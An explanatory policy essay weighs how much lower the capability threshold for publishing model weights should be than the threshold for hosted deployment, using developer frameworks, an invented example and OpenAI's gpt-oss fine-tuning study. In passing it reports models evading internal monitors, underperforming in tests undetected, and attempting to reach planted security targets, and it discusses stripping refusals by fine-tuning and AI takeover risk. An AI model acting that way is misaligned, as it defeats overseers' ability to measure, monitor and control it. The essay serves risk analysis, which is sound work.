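# How far below the hosted-deployment threshold the threshold for open-weight release should sit

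## What an open-release margin is and what it has to cover

An AI model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. A developer can give the public access to a trained model in two main ways. In hosted deployment, the developer keeps the weights and answers requests through a website or programming interface, so it can monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Anthropic's Claude is a hosted model, while the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of their Kimi and GLM models. Some arrangements fall in between, such as sharing weights only with approved researchers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important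 boundary at public download, because after that the developer can no longer update a filter, revoke access or shut the system down.

Many developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, chiefly for help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. They have also published policies that tie precautions to levels of capability, called capability thresholds. Many researchers and some developers think the threshold should be lower for a model whose weights anyone can download than for a hosted one. The open-release margin is how much lower it should be.

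A margin wide enough to remove every risk would keep capable open-weight models from defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News recounted the case in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, alongside a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers use.

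### The two levels that people call "the threshold"

METR, a research nonprofit, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Google DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses tiers of dangerous capability. A model in the High tier significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model in the Critical tier opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. These levels all mark the point at which a developer must add protection, but none marks a point beyond which no amount of protection would be enough.

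Four terms keep these ideas apart:

- The **safeguard threshold** is the capability level above which a developer judges a model unacceptable to deploy without added safeguards.
- The **deployment ceiling** is the highest capability level at which the developer will offer a model as a hosted service, with safeguards in place.
- The **open-release threshold** is the highest capability level at which the developer may publish the weights.
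- The **margin** is the distance from the deployment ceiling down to the open-release threshold.

A proposal to set "the threshold" lower for open weights could mean lower than the safeguard threshold or lower than the deployment ceiling, and the two can be far apart.

The deployment ceiling is also a policy choice, and it changes. OpenAI once committed to releasing no model above "medium risk", but it dropped that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On 1 September 2026 the company placed a model called Astra in the Critical tier for cyber capability and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, prepared it for release with stronger safeguards, so even Critical was not the ceiling. The tiers may change as well. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

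Suppose a developer sets its open-release threshold by subtracting a margin from its hosted-deployment ceiling. If it raises the ceiling because it has built better filters for its hosted service, it should also widen the margin. Otherwise, the open-release threshold rises too, even though the filters don't protect a downloaded copy.

Unless protection built into the weights proves durable, the safeguard threshold looks like an upper limit on the open-release threshold. Models above it need added safeguards, and a published model has few that the developer can count on. The open-release threshold may need to be lower, because a hosted model below the safeguard threshold still sits behind user accounts and an off switch, and the developer may have relied on these without writing it down.

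### What release takes away or leaves uncertain

A margin can cover four things: the loss of hosted safeguards, the capability an attacker adds by modifying the model, later improvements to copies that nobody can recall, and measurement error.

Much of the protection in current practice comes from hosted safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes blocking safeguards and monitoring on top of the training that teaches a model to behave well. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the blocking safeguards or the monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls input and output filters trivial to disable in that situation. The developer also loses its view of how people use the model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological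 weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News credited the discovery partly to the company running the model itself. The margin needed to cover the loss of these safeguards depends on how much risk they were containing, which is presumably greatest for a model near the deployment ceiling.

An attacker can also change the model. Its as-released capability is what it can do as published, with its refusals intact. To estimate what an attacker could get out of it, a tester can apply worst-case fine-tuning (OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning), which is further training to remove the refusals and raise dangerous capability. Removing refusals exposes knowledge the model already had, while training on specialist biology texts, for example, can add to it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences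 can at best make this laborious. Kumari (2026) writes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, reported weakening the refusals of that open-weight model, which still performed most of its normal tasks.

The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards is a weaker protection than it seems. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, after which ordinary users only need to download the result. They also note that some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, which can override its safeguards too. Hosted and open models therefore differ in degree on this point, though a host can still close the customer's account.

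The margin also has to cover improvements made after release. Copies made on the day of release stay in use while people invent better ways to prompt them, equip them with tools and train them further. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that the computing power for fine-tuning keeps getting cheaper and easier to obtain, so more people can modify the models. Hosted models benefit from new methods too, but their developer can respond to problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. This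 component of the margin has to be forecast, because no test on the release date can measure it.

The test itself may be wrong. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, after more evaluations, it concluded that the model had reached it. A revision like this leads to tighter safeguards on a hosted model, but it would have come too late if the weights had already been public.

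Tests can understate a model's danger, and such errors are hard to rule out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". To partly correct for sampling error, Raman and colleagues propose comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than the average result. This helps only if someone has run a suitable test. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all four of the evaluation approaches it proposes, while most met none.

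A developer can add a buffer for later improvement, measurement error or modification by an attacker either by lowering the threshold or by raising the model's score before comparing the two. If the developer scores the model after worst-case fine-tuning, the score already reflects the modifications the tester managed to make, so lowering the threshold for them too would count them twice. Two developers can therefore announce very different margins and be equally strict.

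### Tiers, points, months and compute

Proposals express the margin in at least four units, and there is no fixed rate of exchange between them.

Risk tiers are the coarsest way to express the margin. In OpenAI's biological and chemical category, a High model gives meaningful help to novices making known threats. A Critical model can let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering of a threat without human intervention. These descriptions don't give the distance between the two tiers in test points, or establish that it equals the distance between High and Critical in cyber capability. Microsoft's scale has four levels, from low to critical, so "one tier lower" may not mean the same thing at both companies.

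Test points are a finer unit, but their meaning depends on the test, so ten points on a biology exam can't be compared with ten points on a hacking exercise.

The margin can be expressed in months by using the lag between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. The closed frontier is the set of most capable models whose weights are not public. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points on its index of general capability. Dividing the two gives a conversion rate of 2 points a month, but this describes one index over one short period, and the index doesn't measure danger. On cyber capability alone, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on one set of tasks and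 about as well as one from November 2025 on another, a lag of four or seven months depending on the test.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when dangerous-capability tests cannot yet be run, and both the EU's AI Act and a US executive order (since rescinded) used it to pick out models for scrutiny. But it is an indirect measure. Raman and colleagues caution that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs, and converting compute to test points would require an assumption about how efficiently developers turn compute into higher scores.

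Some proposals use marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. One can state marginal risk in any of these units or without units.

### The missing number

Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, concluded in November 2026 that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". They add that the margin of safety has to be set differently for such models, and they recommend judging several factors together rather than setting a figure. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so the conclusion comes partly from a company that has to make these decisions.

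The finding is better supported as a claim that no agreed, derived threshold exists than as a claim that nobody has proposed one. The source they cite for it is a Partnership on AI paper from July 2024, which can't cover the two years that followed. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues suggested keeping models intended for open release well below the level of a human expert, for example by "setting a threshold at halfway to human expert levels". They justify leaving a margin by pointing to uncertain risk estimates, incomplete elicitation of capabilities and safeguards that fail, but they offer one-half as an example and don't derive it. They also measure down from human expertise, not from any developer's deployment ceiling, so their figure becomes a margin in the sense used here only once someone has located that ceiling on the same scale.

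### An invented example

A single set of numbers lets readers compare the proposals. The developer, the dangerous-capability test and all the scores are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Safeguard threshold | 60 |
| Deployment ceiling | 80 |
| New model, as released | 50 |
| New model, after worst-case fine-tuning | 58 |
| Test error | 5 points |
| Expected gain from methods found after release | 8 points |
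| Best downloadable model, after the same fine-tuning | 55 |
| Closed frontier | 70, rising 2 points a month |

At 50, the new model is below the safeguard threshold, so the developer could offer it as a hosted service without adding safeguards. Whether the developer may publish the weights depends on where the open-release threshold lies and which of the model's two scores the developer compares with it.

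The tester measured the 8-point rise from 50 to 58 by fine-tuning the model. The other 8 points are a forecast of what later methods will add, and nobody can check that forecast before release. Because the test error is 5 points, the true capability behind a score of 58 could be anywhere from 53 to 63.

The example is simpler than any real case because it uses one test in place of the many tests and expert judgments behind an actual decision. It also assumes that the closed frontier advances at a constant pace, so months convert into points, which they do not in AISI's measurements.

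## Releasing only models one risk tier below the deployment ceiling

The simplest proposal borrows the risk tiers that developers already use. If the most dangerous tier a developer will host is High, it publishes weights only for models below High. The argument runs as follows:

1. A hosted model in the higher tier is acceptable only because of its safeguards.
2. Those safeguards do not survive the publication of the weights.
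3. A developer should therefore publish weights only from a tier in which models need no added safeguards.

In the invented example, the tier that needs safeguards runs from 60 to 80. The open-release threshold is therefore 60, and the margin is 20 points. The developer may publish the new model because its score of 50 is below the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply because a developer that has already placed its model in a tier has nothing more to estimate. It assumes that the developer should tolerate the same amount of risk from an open-weight model as from a hosted one. Someone who thinks open weights bring special benefits may reject that assumption but accept the rest of the reasoning.

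### How far hosted safeguards hold

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes three kinds of protection against malicious users. The model can refuse harmful requests robustly enough that users can't trick it into helping. Automated and human monitors can catch people who do get help before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. The company can also give access only to people it trusts. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so outsiders can't tell from it how much of the risk the safeguards have to remove.

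OpenAI did publish results from its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier hosted model. Neither figure would be reassuring if refusals were the only protection. Someone with ten independent tries at a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also runs classifiers (separate programs that screen for abuse) and looks for suspicious accounts. These layers matter a great deal because monitoring can detect a run of failed attempts.

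No developer claims that the protection is complete. Anthropic has warned that making any model fully robust against jailbreaks is "probably impossible", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks and explicitly instructed it to avoid detection. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions.

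Withdrawal has worked better. After a US export control order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, although Cyprus Mail noted that Mythos remained available only to some trusted US organisations.

I think leaky safeguards are a reason to lower the deployment ceiling rather than relax the rule, even though publishing the weights removes less protection when the hosted model has little to begin with.

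Suppose that in the invented example the expected harm from an unprotected model doubles every 5 points. It then grows sixteenfold between 60 and 80, so a hosted model at 80 is as safe as an unprotected model at 60 only if the safeguards prevent about 94% of the harm. If they prevented 91.5%, the ceiling would have to come down to about 78, and if they prevented 59%, to about 66. Refusal rates don't measure harm prevented, so these percentages only illustrate how sensitive the ceiling is. The open-release threshold stays at 60 because the harm from an unprotected model doesn't depend on the safeguards.

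### What survives publication

A developer can no longer monitor use of a model or restrict access to it once anyone can download the weights. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told developers and businesses that in some contexts they would have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections in its hosted products. A hospital or a bank might add them, but an attacker won't. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but only until someone removes them with further training.

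The premise is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A capable model can also cause harm by taking unauthorised actions, and training provides some of the protection against that. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If Astra's restraint comes from its training, a downloaded copy would presumably keep it as long as nobody altered the model.

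However, people do alter models, and not only to attack someone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and adds that standard evaluations often miss the damage. People who run their own copies also have to decide whether to pay for monitoring. Many would probably choose not to, since Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

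### The rule in developers' frameworks

The main text of OpenAI's current framework has no separate capability threshold for publishing weights. The one-tier rule follows from its other requirements, as it did in the first version, from December 2023. That version allowed a model to be deployed only if its "post-mitigation score", which rated its risk after safeguards, was medium or below. A hosted model with high underlying capability could qualify if its safeguards brought the score down to medium, but anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, so it would have to score medium or below without them.

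OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium tiers from the April 2025 version because they had played no operational part in its work. "One tier below High" now means everything below High, a wide band with no divisions. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change in deployment conditions that can make earlier safety reports inapplicable, and it tells testers to fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. It used High as the line when it released gpt-oss-120b, which it judged to be below that tier in biology and cyber capability even after adversarial fine-tuning.

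The security requirements support the same conclusion. OpenAI requires strong security controls for High models in all three of its categories: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, those controls are the only safeguard it lists at the High tier. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said such security was meant to prevent "model exfiltration", or theft of the model, and publishing the weights would defeat that purpose.

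The levels in the policy Anthropic used in 2025, which it has since revised, had a similar implication. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it applied stronger safeguards, including protection of the weights against theft. It did not need a rule for publishing weights because it did not publish Claude's.

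Meta, by contrast, was publishing the weights of its leading models when it issued its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework, which Meta has since replaced, sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk, and the company would not release a high-risk model until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. The same rule covered every form of release, so the nominal margin between the thresholds for hosted deployment and open release was zero. An open-weight model might still have had to be less capable to qualify, since mitigations that users can remove should count for less when the weights are public. Outsiders had little chance to check how Meta weighed such mitigations because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, it published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against the framework and had not committed to publishing one.

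*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered scheme for the whole field, in which developers could release models more openly the more they had demonstrated their safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded the safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no access to the weights. The scheme leaves the thresholds to AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, so it doesn't define tier boundaries or a margin.

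Özcan and colleagues mainly contribute a burden of proof to the one-tier rule, since they want developers to release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer could apply the same standard to tiers by treating a model as High until the evidence rules that out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both strengthened safeguards on hosted models because they could not rule out a higher level. It would be odd to require less certainty for an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse.

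### What happens when the ceiling rises

In April 2025, OpenAI's guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. High was therefore the highest tier it could host, and models one tier below that needed no safeguards. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, a Critical model, as a hosted service. Taken literally, the one-tier rule would now allow the company to release the weights of High models, even though its framework requires safeguards before it deploys them.

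The same thing can happen in the invented example. If the developer raises its ceiling from 80 to 100 and adds a tier to match, one tier below the ceiling is now 80. Under the argument from safeguards, the open-release threshold is still 60, so the margin becomes 40 points, or two tiers. A sounder rule would set the open-release threshold at the safeguard threshold and let the margin vary with the ceiling.

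Astra also doesn't fit the idea of a single ceiling, because OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The benchmark results OpenAI published came from a version with that access, not the default service. Publishing the weights would give everyone at least what the vetted users have, so a comparison with the default service would understate what the release adds.

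### How wide a tier is

Developers define risk tiers by the harm a model could enable, which doesn't ensure that the steps between tiers are equal. OpenAI defines a model as High in cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. The step from High to Critical combines harder targets, more original attacks and more autonomy.

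In biology, a High model helps novices make known threats, while a Critical model helps experts make new ones. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, while a Critical model can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be OpenAI making generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. "One tier" therefore refers to three different distances, and there is no obvious way to convert between them.

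OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026 and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months later. This gap is only a rough measure of the High tier's width, because neither date marks when a model crossed a boundary.

The February date is precautionary. Treating a model as High doesn't require proof that it has reached the threshold, so the real crossing may have come later. The Critical date depends on when OpenAI was satisfied with its evidence. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described that evidence as preliminary. If OpenAI had applied February's precautionary standard to Astra, the interval would have ended after six months, on 7 August, when the company said it could not rule out the Critical level.

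Capability also rises in jumps from one model to the next. Astra may be just above the Critical threshold or well past it. Its perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, can't show which, because no model can score above 100%. OpenAI also affected the timing by pausing some of Astra's training for two weeks and delaying parts of its development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

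Measured in months, the High tier looks at least twice as wide in biology as in cyber capability, and perhaps a good deal wider. OpenAI recalled that in June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. When it designated Astra more than fourteen months later, it announced a Critical finding only for cyber capability. A company that applied "one tier below" to both would hold back open models for very different lengths of time. In the invented example, where the closed frontier rises 2 points a month, the 20-point tier takes ten months to cross.

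A wide tier doesn't give much protection against a mistake at its lower edge. In the example, an unprotected model becomes unacceptable at 60, so the 20 points up to the ceiling only make up for the loss of hosted safeguards. A model that scores 59 passes as easily as one that scores 50, although a small testing error or a modest later improvement would put it over the line. OpenAI regards any one-time measurement of a frontier model's capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. The framework's suggested remedies are a test method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper estimate of the score. A developer could use the upper estimate when deciding whether to publish weights.

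### Whether benefits can justify crossing the line

A release could break the one-tier rule and still do more good than harm. In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantified this possibility for open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. That capability is roughly where OpenAI's High tier for biology begins.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes them and hosted models have good safeguards. Most of the total comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He put the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million and guessed that these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of the 100,000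 depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1 points and on the weight given to even deadlier outbreaks. He called the estimate quite uncertain, largely because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

If these were the only effects, Greenblatt would agree with the one-tier rule. Valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output beyond what hosted access already adds, and he doubted it would.

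The risk of AI takeover, in which humans lose control to extremely capable AI systems, changes his conclusion. He put the chance at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internal workings, remove its refusals and retrain it for safety experiments. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Since 100,000 people are about 0.0012% of the world's population, a year of open release would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the expected share killed by 0.0012 percentage points.

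Greenblatt's advice was more cautious than this arithmetic suggests. He would not campaign for such releases, and he thought a company that made one unilaterally would be acting aggressively. But he also thought that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not oppose them or push for an earlier cut-off. He expected open release to become harmful at higher capability levels, for instance once models could speed up AI research by about half, copy and sustain themselves without human help, or significantly accelerate the development of biological weapons. In the invented example, his reasoning would move the open-release threshold from 60 towards 80.

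The size of the benefit is the weakest part of the case. Greenblatt did not fully justify it, and he acknowledged that open models could also help outsiders advance AI capabilities, which he thought was probably bad on balance. The benefit needed to break even looks small, but a harm of the same size would double the loss. Nobody has measured either effect, so the answer depends largely on a guess about whether the net effect is good or bad.

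Much of the research benefit might also be available without a public download. Greenblatt accepted that the case for open weights would be substantially weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. The verified downloads in *Beyond the Binary* would give researchers that access and let them modify the weights, while keeping the weights from most would-be attackers. Verified downloads would do less for public awareness than open release, and a researcher could leak a copy, but a developer should compare open release with them as well as with a purely hosted service.

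An error in the estimate would also be hard to correct after the weights were published. If the true toll were a million deaths a year, a hosted service could tighten its filters, but the published copies would remain in use. Greenblatt thought better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models at this level. That is a reason to put the screening in place before publishing the weights, since people would otherwise die while governments were still setting it up.

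Finally, the estimate covers biology and doesn't transfer directly to cyber capability, where defenders may gain more from an open model and attacks usually kill fewer people. Someone would have to redo the calculation for each category, and it matters who does it. Greenblatt objected to a company acting alone because he thought an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, ought to make such a decision. Under the current framework, OpenAI's own leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of its board.

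## Testing the model after worst-case fine-tuning

The one-tier rule sets the open-release threshold at the safeguard threshold but doesn't specify which version of the model the developer should test. An attacker who downloads a model that scores 50 can train it to score higher. Another proposal therefore keeps the same threshold but applies it to the model after worst-case fine-tuning. Before release, the developer trains its own model as an attacker would, tests the strongest version it can make, and publishes the original weights only if that version scores below the threshold.

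Tse and colleagues' framework adopts this principle. They think the developer of an open-weight model should judge it by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, while the developer of a hosted model can judge the system as it actually runs. An open-weight model would then cross the same threshold with a lower score as released. They call testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before publishing weights.

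In the invented example, the new model scores 58 after worst-case fine-tuning. That is below 60, so it passes. If the developer adds the 5-point test error as a precaution, the figure becomes 63 and the model fails.

To compare this with the one-tier rule, it helps to work back to the as-released score. Fine-tuning added 8 points, so a model with that gain has to score below 52 as released, or below 47 with the error included. Counting down from the deployment ceiling of 80, the margin is 28 or 33 points. The larger figure breaks down like this:

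margin = (deployment ceiling − safeguard threshold) + gain from fine-tuning + allowance for error = 20 + 8 + 5 = 33

The 20 points are the one-tier margin, which makes up for the loss of hosted safeguards. The 8 points are measured, so nobody has to choose them in advance, but they apply only to this model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A developer that measured 8 points on a small model and reused the figure for a large one would probably set the as-released threshold too high.

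The tester removes superficial refusals first, so they can't help a model pass, but a model can still pass because the testing was weak. A developer that fine-tunes badly will measure too small a gain, calculate too narrow a margin and perhaps publish a model that a better attacker could push over the threshold.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of other open-weight models had been reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what the models could do after fine-tuning by an attacker. OpenAI tested the biology and cyber capabilities of a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It left out AI self-improvement because it thought the model was far from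 High capability in that area and that some extra training was unlikely to change this.

The team first removed the refusals using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

For biology, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning while the model searched the web. They added specialist material, some of it meant to help the model find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts. For cyber capability, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

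They compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from it by jailbreaking.

Most of the biology scores appear only in charts. Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary of the paper, gives them as numbers, which readers should treat as approximate. The expert baselines in the last column come from Wallace and colleagues, except the TroubleshootingBench baseline, which comes from OpenAI's model card. OpenAI did not calculate all the baselines the same way.

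| Biology test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Fully fine-tuned | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to find in print) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
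| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The fully fine-tuned model scored higher than the released one on these tests, by amounts ranging from about 2 points on ProtocolQA to more than 70 on the long-form questions. To turn these results into one margin, a developer would have to decide which test mattered most.

The largest gain, on the long-form questions, came partly from removing refusals. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5. Measured from the version without refusals, the gains on the four tests shrink to between 2 and 9 points. That version is probably the fairer baseline for comparing open and hosted models, since OpenAI also makes refusal-free versions of hosted models such as ChatGPT agent.

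Much of the remaining gain came from training the model to browse the web. This raised its score on the tacit-knowledge test from 67.0 to 75.4, while the specialist biology material added only 0.3 points. On the long-form questions, the specialist material added 4.6 points.

On these figures, the fully fine-tuned model scores below o3 on all four tests. The August 2025 text of the paper puts it one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI's model card says o3 scored highest, and Zhang gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points. The disagreement hardly matters because the error ranges on some of the tests are several points wide.

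Results from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, matter more. On its four tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, so "below o3" fairly describes OpenAI's internal tests but not all the evidence. Full training may even have made the model worse at virology. Papernotes gives a score of 42.2 for the version that only had its refusals removed and 36.4 for the fully fine-tuned one. An attacker would keep whichever version worked best for the job, so a tester should use the highest score from any version.

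Fine-tuning did little for cyber capability. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the error range, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The released model hadn't refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Even the fine-tuned model left its browser unused 74% of the time. It tended to fail because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which more hacking practice didn't fix. Several other methods added at most 4 points.

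OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either category. The comparison with o3 supports this only as far as o3 was itself clearly below High. METR (2025), an outside reviewer of the study's method, describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a model slightly weaker than o3 might be only just below it. The ProtocolQA result is more reassuring, because fine-tuned gpt-oss scored only about half as well as the experts.

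The cyber result is also more than a year old. On one of AISI's sets of cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model from February 2026, the month OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber capability. Before fine-tuning, a model like GLM-5.2 would probably be much closer to the threshold, so a gain of a few points could decide whether it crossed it.

### What METR's review changed

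OpenAI asked a small group of outsiders, including METR, to check its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts, and met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI had put through the same process. METR therefore gave its advice before OpenAI ran the revised experiments on gpt-oss.

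OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. The recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as highly urgent, and paid particular attention to ProtocolQA. By its count, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, which did not yet include TroubleshootingBench, so much of the case that a model was below High depended on ProtocolQA. (For tacit knowledge, OpenAI also had an expert baseline of 63%, lower than the 80% in the table.) An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training material that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, reported how the model behaved with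 only its refusals removed, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and showed for one test how scores changed when the model used more computing power to answer.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered highly urgent. The changes included TroubleshootingBench, a new test whose questions were not available online for a model to memorise.

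In the urgent recommendation that remained unresolved, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds it had written down before testing. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

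In the invented example, an outsider in METR's position would know that the model scored 58 but not that the threshold was 60. They could not tell whether the model had passed by 2 points or by 20, or whether the developer had moved the threshold after seeing the score. METR suggests that developers could share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

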